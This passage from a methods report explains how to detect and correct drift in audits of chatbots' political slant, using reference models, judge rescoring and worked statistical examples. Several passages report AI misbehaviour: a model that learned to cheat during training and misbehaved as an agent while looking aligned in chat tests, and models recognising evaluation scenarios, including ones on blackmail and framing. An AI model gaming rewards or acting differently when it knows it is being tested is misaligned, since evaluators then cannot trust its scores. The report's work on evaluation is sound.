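Evaluators often publish their questions so that others can check and repeat the work. Later models may train on those questions, or on articles that discuss the right answers. A provider might also deliberately train a model on similar questions to improve its behaviour.

The evidence that this distorts measured values is less direct than the evidence on shared judges. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that had learned to cheat during training and become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat more than its behaviour elsewhere, so it looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent.

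Familiar tests can also become unusable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three families of scenarios, which tested whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. Haiku's output often included remarks that it was in a test, and Anthropic no longer trusted the results to represent real situations. Publication may not have made the tests recognizable, since such exotic scenarios look artificial anyway. Anthropic had reported results on such scenarios for earlier models, so the decision left a gap for anyone tracking the scores from model to model.

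Leaked questions bias the scores of models trained after the questions were published, and therefore any trend measured by comparing those models with older ones. Comparing two waves of testing on the same snapshot should be safe if the weights really are fixed, unless the model can find the questions through web search. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 includes blocklists for two benchmarks, presumably to keep the model away from sites that might contain the answers.

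### Reducing the shared error

An evaluator can keep some questions unpublished and compare the two sets. In this invented example, the figures are shares of right-leaning answers:

| Questions | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published two years ago | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Never published | 31% | 33% | +2 points |

If the two sets cover the same topics at the same difficulty, the 10-point gap suggests that the new version learned something specific to the published questions. However, readers cannot check unpublished questions for loaded wording, and the provider still receives every question the evaluator sends. An evaluator could publish each set after its last use and replace it with a new one, running both in one wave to measure the difference between them. Keeping questions unpublished does not remove errors from shared judges, and a model can recognise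 that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

An auditor can correct for a judge's bias by having people score a random subset of the answers. The auditor estimates the bias as the average difference between the judge's labels and the people's, then subtracts it from the full results. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of answers and raises the share labeled right-leaning by a net 5 points, the margin of error on that bias is about 6 points with 200 human-scored answers and about 2.8 with 1,000. To correct a trend, the auditor needs a human-scored subset from each wave, which raises the margin on the change to about 3.9 points even with 1,000 answers in each.

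Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it scores, no statistical correction can cut the human-scored data needed by more than half. Human scorers can share errors too, especially if they all come from one political side. A subset scored by people with a range of views is still the best check on judges that agree with one another, because those people's errors are less likely to match the judges'.

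More realistic tasks make a test harder to recognise, and some clues are easy to remove. Li and colleagues describe a spreadsheet request ending with a note that someone would also grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 classified the request as real business work. Models can still recognise some realistic tasks as tests. When asked about the purpose of transcripts from two benchmarks built from practical work, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that it was to get a task done. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it usually answered that they came from a benchmark.

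An auditor can go further and start from real conversations, with the users' permission. The auditor removes the chatbot's last reply and has the current version write a new one. Every version continues the same conversations, so the mix of topics stays fixed. But the earlier replies still come from another model, and their style affects how realistic the conversation seems. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all the models judged conversations with one Claude model the most realistic, and replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the differences between sources.

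Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of the values that Claude expressed in conversations with its users. Nobody had written those conversations as a test, so there was none for the model to recognise. But outsiders usually cannot see such records, and the company still needs a judge to label them.

The users also change, which brings back the problem of the 2012 polls. Suppose a chatbot urges caution in 10% of conversations about programming and 40% of those about health:

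| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Programming conversations | 80% | 60% |
| Health conversations | 20% | 40% |
| Conversations in which the chatbot urges caution | 16% | 22% |

The chatbot treats each topic exactly as before, and appears more cautious only because the mix of topics changed. Reweighting October's conversations to April's mix brings the figure back to 16%.

That correction works only for differences that the records capture. In the Xbox survey, adjusting for age, sex and education left a false swing that disappeared only when the researchers also adjusted for people's politics. Similarly, the people asking health questions in October might be more seriously ill than those in April, so an unchanged chatbot would urge caution more often. If the auditor had kept a fixed set of April's conversations, replaying them through the October version would help to distinguish a change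 in the chatbot from a change in its users.

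## Pooling several evaluators' results: a worked example

An analyst can pool several evaluators' audits of one chatbot in much the same way as Jackman pooled the Australian polls. There is no election result to fix the level, but a model whose weights never change can partly serve the same purpose. The example below uses invented numbers, few enough to check by hand.

### Adapting the polling model

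Jackman's model treats a poll result as the sum of real support, a house effect and chance. An audit often covers several chatbots at once, so its model needs one more term:

score = the model's value at that wave + the evaluator's bias at that wave + evaluator-by-model interaction + noise

In symbols, when evaluator e scores model m in wave w:

y = v(m, w) + b(e, w) + g(e, m) + ε

The analyst wants to know v. The bias b shifts an evaluator's scores for every model in a wave by the same amount, and it can change between waves, for instance when the evaluator replaces its judge. The interaction g covers effects specific to one pairing of evaluator and model, such as a judge that scores one company's style of writing too low. The noise ε is the chance variation between runs.

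If every evaluator's bias can change freely, the scores for one chatbot cannot show whether its value rose or all the biases did. A reference model settles this. It is an open-weight model that each evaluator runs on its own hardware, from the same file and with the same settings in every wave. Its value stays the same, so if an evaluator's score for it changes by more than chance, the evaluator's instrument must have changed. Subtracting the score of the reference model R from the score of the target X in the same wave removes b:

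X − R = [v(X, w) − v(R)] + [g(e, X) − g(e, R)] + noise

Unlike an election result, R can show only how far X has moved, not where either model stands politically.

The analyst also has to decide how v can move over time. Jackman used a random walk because voters usually change their minds a few at a time, but a provider can replace a chatbot overnight. Suppose a chatbot's score is 0 until a new release moves it to 6, and an evaluator measures it every week with a standard error of 1.5. A random walk with a typical step of 1 point a week spreads the jump over several weeks. Its estimates are about 1 and 2 for the last two weeks before the release, then about 4 and 5 for the first two weeks after it. A reader would conclude that the chatbot started to move before the release and that the release changed it by only 2 points.

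When the release dates are known, it is better to let the value jump on those dates and hold it constant in between. But providers also make unannounced changes, and Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in 2024. A more cautious model therefore allows small changes every week and an occasional large one on any date. With only two waves, the choice of model makes no difference, because the model needs just one value for each wave.

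### Three answers from the same scores

In this invented example, scores run from −100 (left) to +100 (right). Evaluators A and B audit X and R in both waves. Before wave 2, A replaces its judge and evaluator C joins.

| Wave | Evaluator | Target X | Reference R | X minus R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | B | 32 | 22 | 10 |
| 2 | A, with a new judge | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | B | 36 | 22 | 14 |
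| 2 | C | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The average of all scores for X rises by 0.7, from 26.0 to 26.7, so X seems to have barely changed. The two evaluators who took part in both waves report changes of +10 and +4, an average of +7. Relative to R, X rises by 4, from +10 to +14.

The plain average hides most of the change in X because C joined in wave 2 and scores everything low. Its score for R is 16 points below A's and 22 below B's. Leaving C out fixes this but doesn't correct for A's new judge. A's score for R rose by 6 points although R had not changed, which suggests that the new judge accounts for 6 points of the 10-point rise A reported for X. B's score for R stayed at 22, so there is no sign that B's instrument changed. Subtracting the 6 points from A's result leaves a rise of 4 points, the same as B's.

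If B had dropped out before wave 2, the plain average for X would have fallen from 26 to 22, but the change relative to R would still have been +4.

The correction has also worked on real data, which are messier. Chen and colleagues studied Chatbot Arena votes on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. Tracking each model separately would have suggested that nearly all of them were getting worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues then used votes on pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become, and subtracted that estimate. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month.

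The correction removed 86% of the false trend. But the remaining 0.19 points a month adds up to more than 2 points a year, and four of the 18 models still showed a significant trend, three upwards and one downwards. An analyst tracking a single target could not tell such a leftover trend from drift.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a similar result for student essays. All five changes of judge version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Calibrating the judges on essays that people had already scored reduced a false 133-point decline in a group's average to 0.1 points, but the judges still disagreed about individual essays.

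### How certain the answer is

Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and all the errors are independent. The gap between X and R then has a variance of 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. Averaging two evaluators halves this to 2.25 in each wave, and comparing two waves doubles it again. The 95% margin of error for A and B alone is therefore:

1.96 × √(2.25 + 2.25) = 4.2

The result is 4 ± 4.2, which just includes zero. Without subtracting R, the same two evaluators give 7 ± 2.9. That interval is narrower because it leaves out R's noise, but the 7 includes the effect of A's new judge.

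With C, three evaluators contribute to wave 2, and the variance there falls to 4.5 / 3 = 1.5. The margin becomes:

1.96 × √(2.25 + 1.5) = 3.8

The estimated shift is 4 ± 3.8, so the interval excludes zero. The conclusion changes from "no clear change" to "a significant shift to the right" because of an evaluator who did not audit X in wave 1.

This calculation assumes that the evaluators would all find the same gap between X and R if there were no noise. Suppose instead that their gaps differ with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because some judges read X's style as more conservative than others do, and that each evaluator's own peculiarity is stable. When A and B are compared with their own earlier results, these peculiarities cancel. C has no earlier result, so C's peculiarity stays in the estimate with a weight of 1/3. Adding C also lowers the weight of A and B from 1/2 in wave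 1 to 1/3 in wave 2, so a sixth of each of theirs remains as well. The extra variance is:

3² × (1/6² + 1/6² + 1/3²) = 1.5

The result is now 4 ± 4.5, which is less precise than the result without C. The best weight for C, 1/9, would reduce the margin to 4.04, still slightly too wide to exclude zero.

The conclusion depends on the size of the interaction. The interval excludes zero only if the interaction's standard deviation is below about 1.6 points with equal weights, or about 2.4 with the best weights. Three evaluators are too few to show whether it is. Their gaps in wave 2 are identical, but each has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the agreement could be luck.

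Zhu and colleagues published MT-Bench scores for five models and five judges. On the ten-point scale, the judges' average offsets, or house effects, have a standard deviation of about 0.64, and the interactions between judge and model have one of about 0.57. For the three strongest models alone, the interactions shrink to about 0.2 while the house effects stay at about 0.7. These scores measure quality rather than politics, but they suggest that interactions can be as large as house effects when the models are very different and much smaller when they are alike. The correction is therefore likely to work better when the reference model is closer to the target in ability and style.

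A's new judge is a further source of doubt because it may have its own peculiarities. If A's gap in wave 2 includes an interaction unrelated to the old one, the two no longer cancel, and the margin for A and B alone grows to 5.9.

| Assumption about interactions | Evaluators | Change in X relative to R |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 4 ± 4.2 |
| None | A, B and C | 4 ± 3.8 |
| Stable, standard deviation 3 | A and B | 4 ± 4.2 |
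| Stable, standard deviation 3 | A, B and C | 4 ± 4.5 |
| Standard deviation 3, and A's changed with its judge | A and B | 4 ± 5.9 |

This table is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions to check whether the conclusion holds. Here it does not hold under all of them. X probably moved to the right by a few points, but these five audits are also consistent with no change.

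### What a reference model cannot correct

Subtracting R removes only errors that affect X and R equally. If something raises only X's score between the waves, the calculation counts it as drift. Rescoring archived answers narrows down the cause, because the answers are fixed and any change in their scores must come from the judge.

| What changed between the waves | Scores of archived answers | Scores of R's new answers | Scores of X's new answers |
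|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Change | Change | Change |
| Question wording or answer format | Stay the same | Change | Change |
| The access route to X | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| How often X recognises the test | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| News that X finds through web search | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |
| X's answers to ordinary users | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

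The last four rows are identical, so neither check can distinguish those explanations. The evaluators have to control for them in the design by using the same route each time, switching off search and making the questions hard to recognise as a test.

In the example, an effect of 4 points on X alone, shared by all the evaluators in wave 2, would account for the entire result. An effect on only one of the three evaluators would have to be 12 points to do the same. But a shared effect of just over 0.2 points would make the change non-significant, because the interval of 4 ± 3.8 starts at 0.2. Adding evaluators would not reduce this risk. If an analyst thinks that such shared effects are typically about 2 points, the margin for all three evaluators should be 5.5 points, even with no interactions.

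A new judge can also move X's and R's scores in opposite directions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Google's Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. If R's answers resemble the weak proposals and X's the strong ones, the new judge would raise X's score by 0.43 and lower R's by 0.80. Subtracting R would then turn an error of 0.43 into one of 1.23.

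No single adjustment could have corrected those scores. When Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line from Gemma 3's scores to Gemma 4's, it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. The updated version of Mistral's judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. An audit that relied on this judge might have found no drift because nearly every answer got the same score.

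Zhang and Yang therefore suggest testing a new judge on a fixed set of items before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the evaluator should not use it. If its ranking differs from the old judge's by more than the old judge's inconsistency would explain, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. A simple correction is enough only if the scores have shifted but the order has stayed the same. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of the data, but the results from two later judge updates fitted the scheme.

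In the worked example, A could run a similar check by having its new judge rescore the archived wave 1 answers. Suppose R's score rises from 10 to 16. If X's score rises from 20 to 26, the new judge has added 6 points to both, and the correction is right. If X's score rises to 30, the new judge accounts for all 10 points of the change that A reported, and A has no evidence that X changed.

### A protocol for joint audits

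The evaluators should first agree on a common set of questions and a scoring scale. Each can add its own questions, but a 4-point difference must mean the same thing in every audit for the results to be pooled. The political audits from 2026 could not have been pooled this way because they shared neither questions nor a scale.

They also need to choose the reference models, and three are better than one. If the reference models' errors are independent, averaging three reduces the margin for A and B from 4.2 to 3.4 points. If their scores shift by different amounts, the evaluators know that their instruments do not treat all models alike. Everyone should use the same weight files, software versions and numerical precision. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that rounding differences between hardware set-ups can make seemingly identical runs diverge.

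The evaluators should publish an analysis plan before the first wave. Without one, an analyst in this example could use the same five audits to report a change of 0.7, 7 or 4 points, and could find the 4-point change significant or not depending on what they assume about C. The plan should fix the weights, the treatment of newcomers and refusals, the assumed range of interactions and the smallest change that would matter. Zhang and Yang locked their prompts and analysis code before each stage of their study and logged 17 later amendments. A plan also makes failed predictions visible. Sunkavalli predicted that new judge versions would change the scores but not their agreement with human graders, and reported that this was wrong in four of five cases.

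The plan should also state how often the evaluators will test for a change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated the common practice of repeating a test at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. Li applied this to a fixed set of human-labelled answers that the current judge kept rescoring. When the judge was switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs.

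Each wave should include as many evaluators from the previous wave as possible. If C had also audited X and R in wave 1, the margin would have been 3.4 points, however large the stable interactions were. C's wave 2 results are still useful as a baseline for its wave 3 results. Evaluators who plan to leave should overlap with their replacements for at least one wave.

Replicate runs help even more in this example. If A and B each ran their audits twice in every wave, on different days, the margin would fall to 2.9 points, provided the two runs' errors are independent. That is a better use of money than recruiting C for wave 2 only. The replicates would also show whether the assumed standard error of 1.5 points is realistic.

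Evaluators should keep every answer and every raw reply from the judge. *The Moving Target* (2026), which tracked score changes across releases of open models, did not keep the decisions on individual items, so it had to compare the changes with a simulated no-drift benchmark instead of testing them item by item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends rescoring a fixed set of items whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and on a regular schedule, such as once a quarter.

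The rescored set can be small if the changes are large. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five judge changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. The study also lost one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, when the provider cut off access after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it scored the English ones. Evaluators should therefore bring in a successor before the old judge becomes unavailable.

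Finally, the evaluators should release the raw data and both the raw and corrected scores, as Chen and colleagues advise. A reader who doubts the assumption about C can then redo the calculation with a different one. Zhang and Yang released all 14,882 of their judge calls, and Sunkavalli released more than 110,000. The evaluators can release any questions kept secret from model developers after using them for the last time.

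### Software for the calculation

With more evaluators and waves, the calculation needs a computer. One suitable framework is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. It applies hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. These models use partial pooling and can handle groups with very different amounts of data. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average across all questions gives 78%, because most test reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two areas' scores. In a pooled audit, the same approach can stop an evaluator who publishes far more results than the others from dominating the average.

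Luettgau and colleagues mention comparing runs from different dates as a possible use, but their worked examples do not include such a comparison. Their models also require the analyst to state a prior, a range of plausible values for each unknown, before seeing the data. With three evaluators, the prior for the interaction would largely decide whether the change in X counts as significant, so it helps that other people can see the choice and dispute it.

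The terms for judges come from a companion paper by researchers at the institute. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a score through a sum of effects:

β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model)

Here β₁ is a grader's leniency and β₃ is the interaction, which Dubois and colleagues use to test whether graders favour models from their own family. Another version sorts graders into groups, such as people and language models, and estimates an average for each group. An analyst could use the same structure to group evaluators who share a judge. The paper's examples all use simulated data.

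Other methods supply different parts of the model:

| Source | Part it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Partial pooling, unequal amounts of data, explicit priors | Evaluator bias and a reference model |
| Dubois and colleagues | Leniency, interaction between grader and model, groups of graders | Change over time |
| Patel and colleagues | Judge leniency when some scores are missing | Interaction between judge and model |
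| Messing | Predicted error of a planned design | Interaction between the tested model and the judge |
| Chen and colleagues | Monthly effects estimated from frozen models | Separate biases for several evaluators |

A newcomer's results are much easier to use when the evaluators have scored many of the same models. Patel and colleagues could place a new model using just one judge's scores because all five of their judges had scored the same 53 model configurations. The estimate was typically within 0.13 logits of the full panel's and never more than three places away in the ranking. C, by comparison, shares only one reference model with the other evaluators.

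An analyst still has to combine these parts, letting each evaluator's bias change from wave to wave while the reference model's value stays fixed. The *HiBayES* software accepts custom models, reads logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework, and keeps a versioned record of the data, code and results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as largely absent from AI evaluation practice and finds that simpler methods can produce false differences between models.

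A statistical model can fit well and still rest on poor measurements. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, combined six judges' ratings in a hierarchical Bayesian model that passed the usual technical checks. But when the judges rated answers known to be correct, they gave high marks to only 73.3% of them, compared with 97.5% when they could see the right answer. Guerra and colleagues recommend testing the scale on answers of known quality and reporting each judge's results separately. An audit of political slant could do something similar by including in every wave texts written to lean clearly left, clearly right or neither way, and checking that each evaluator's judge still puts them in the right order.
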